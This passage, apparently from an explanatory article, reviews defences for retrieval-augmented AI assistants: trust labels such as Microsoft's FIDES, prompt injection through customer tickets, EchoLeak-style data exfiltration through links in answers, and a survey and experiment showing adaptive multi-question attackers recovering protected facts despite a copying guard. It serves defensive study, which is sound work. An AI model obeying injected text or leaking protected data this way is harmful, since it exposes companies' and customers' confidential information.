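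Labels are less restrictive than a rule that lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. With labels, a support agent's assistant can read a ticket and the staff wiki together, and the system limits only its later actions.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) designed a system of this kind called FIDES. Microsoft added it to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES can either block a forbidden action or ask a person to approve it. By default, it also keeps untrusted text away from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a summary, which still counts as untrusted.

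The guarantee again depends on the labels. Microsoft's release treats text from unlabelled sources as trusted and public, so the system fails open. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default, and it clearly should for a corpus that includes customers' tickets.

Labels can also block too much. One ticket in the prompt makes the rest of the session untrusted, even if the ticket was irrelevant. A system could label each passage separately, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its input as one stream, which makes it hard to decide which parts to track. The paper also describes controlled exceptions, such as releasing one approved figure or treating a checked document as trusted for one purpose. *APPA* (2026) warns that people asked to approve exceptions may tire of the requests and approve them without much thought.

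The check also has to cover every way data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's program displayed the answer, so a system that checked only the model's tool calls would have missed it. The company would need to treat any image or link in an answer that points outside the company as a message to an outsider.

None of this prevents the assistant from repeating false information. If a customer's ticket falsely gives the refund period as 90 days, the assistant can repeat that to a support agent without taking any restricted action. Limiting the second model to a fixed set of replies doesn't solve the problem because, as *APPA* explains, a malicious source can still cause a false value that the format allows. For example, if the permitted replies are 14, 30 and 90 days, the model can still return 90. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends adding labels on top of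 ordinary access control, and the false refund period is a reason to keep validation too.

### What 118 studies measured

Most evidence for the individual layers comes from the people who designed them. For an October 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues searched for studies of RAG protection published up to mid-July and found 8,978 distinct records. They confirmed 118 papers that tested a defence and had 32 trained annotators classify them, two to a paper.

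Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported that protection got worse. Liu and colleagues caution against concluding that the problem is nearly solved. The attacker couldn't ask any questions in 25 papers, could ask only one in 51, and could ask several fixed in advance in 31. Only 11 papers let the attacker adapt each question to the previous answer, as a real person would. Some attacks, such as planting a document, don't require questions, but adaptive questioning is the most important test of a defence against a reader trying to extract data.

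Only 16 papers considered an attacker who was an authorised user, like the support agent who copies out tickets. Seventy-two papers reported results without any measure of statistical uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell small improvements from chance.

The papers also used "protection" to mean different things. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked, either in answers or through reconstruction from the index. Others measured whether a search returned forbidden documents, whether an owner could prove that someone had used their collection, or whether planted text changed the answer. Some papers presented summarising retrieved passages as a defence against copying, and others as a defence against poisoning. A company can't assume that a method tested for one purpose will work for another.

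The most common test collections were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which contain little sensitive information. The Enron emails appeared in only 12 papers. A low leak rate on encyclopedia articles may only reflect how little sensitive information they contain.

Liu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. People wrote three questions about each document, hidden from the attacker, to test whether the attacker had obtained its facts. One defence was a copying guard that removed any run of eight tokens matching a protected document. Another told the model to summarise in its own words, and a permission filter removed documents the user wasn't allowed to access.

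An automated attacker asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-8B, on 40 documents that the user had no permission to quote:

| Defences | Answers with at least 20 copied tokens | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Copying guard | 0% | 48.3% |
| Guard and summary | 0% | 39.2% |
| Guard and permission filter | 0% | 22.5% |
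| All three | 0% | 27.5% |

The copying guard prevented all copying, yet the attacker still recovered nearly half of the facts. A test with a single question would have missed almost all of this leakage, because the guarded system revealed only 3.3% of the facts after one question and 5% after two.

The permission filter made the largest difference. Adding the summary to the guard and filter was another case in which an extra layer brought no measurable benefit. The share of recovered facts was slightly higher with the summary, but with only 40 documents, that increase could easily be chance.

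Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training instead of the documents. With the copying guard, the attacker still obtained 63% of the facts from Wikipedia, which the model had probably seen in training, and 24% of those from scientific papers. Human raters also assessed a separate set of 18 answers per model and defence. With the guard, the share of answers that gave away substantial content fell from 33% to zero for Qwen3-8B, but only from 67% to 39% for a second model, Phi-4. The protection from a copying guard therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the questions.

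How much protection the layers give also depends on what the company wants to protect. The user could ask about some of the 40 documents but not quote them. Preventing copying may be enough for a publisher that sells access to its articles, but for a company protecting salaries, a paraphrase is as bad as a quotation.

Missing permission labels also led to copying. In the comparison described earlier, the system that failed open let through one in eight forbidden documents, and the models copied long passages from most or all of those (9.4 to 12.5% of all forbidden documents). Wrong labels let through as many documents.
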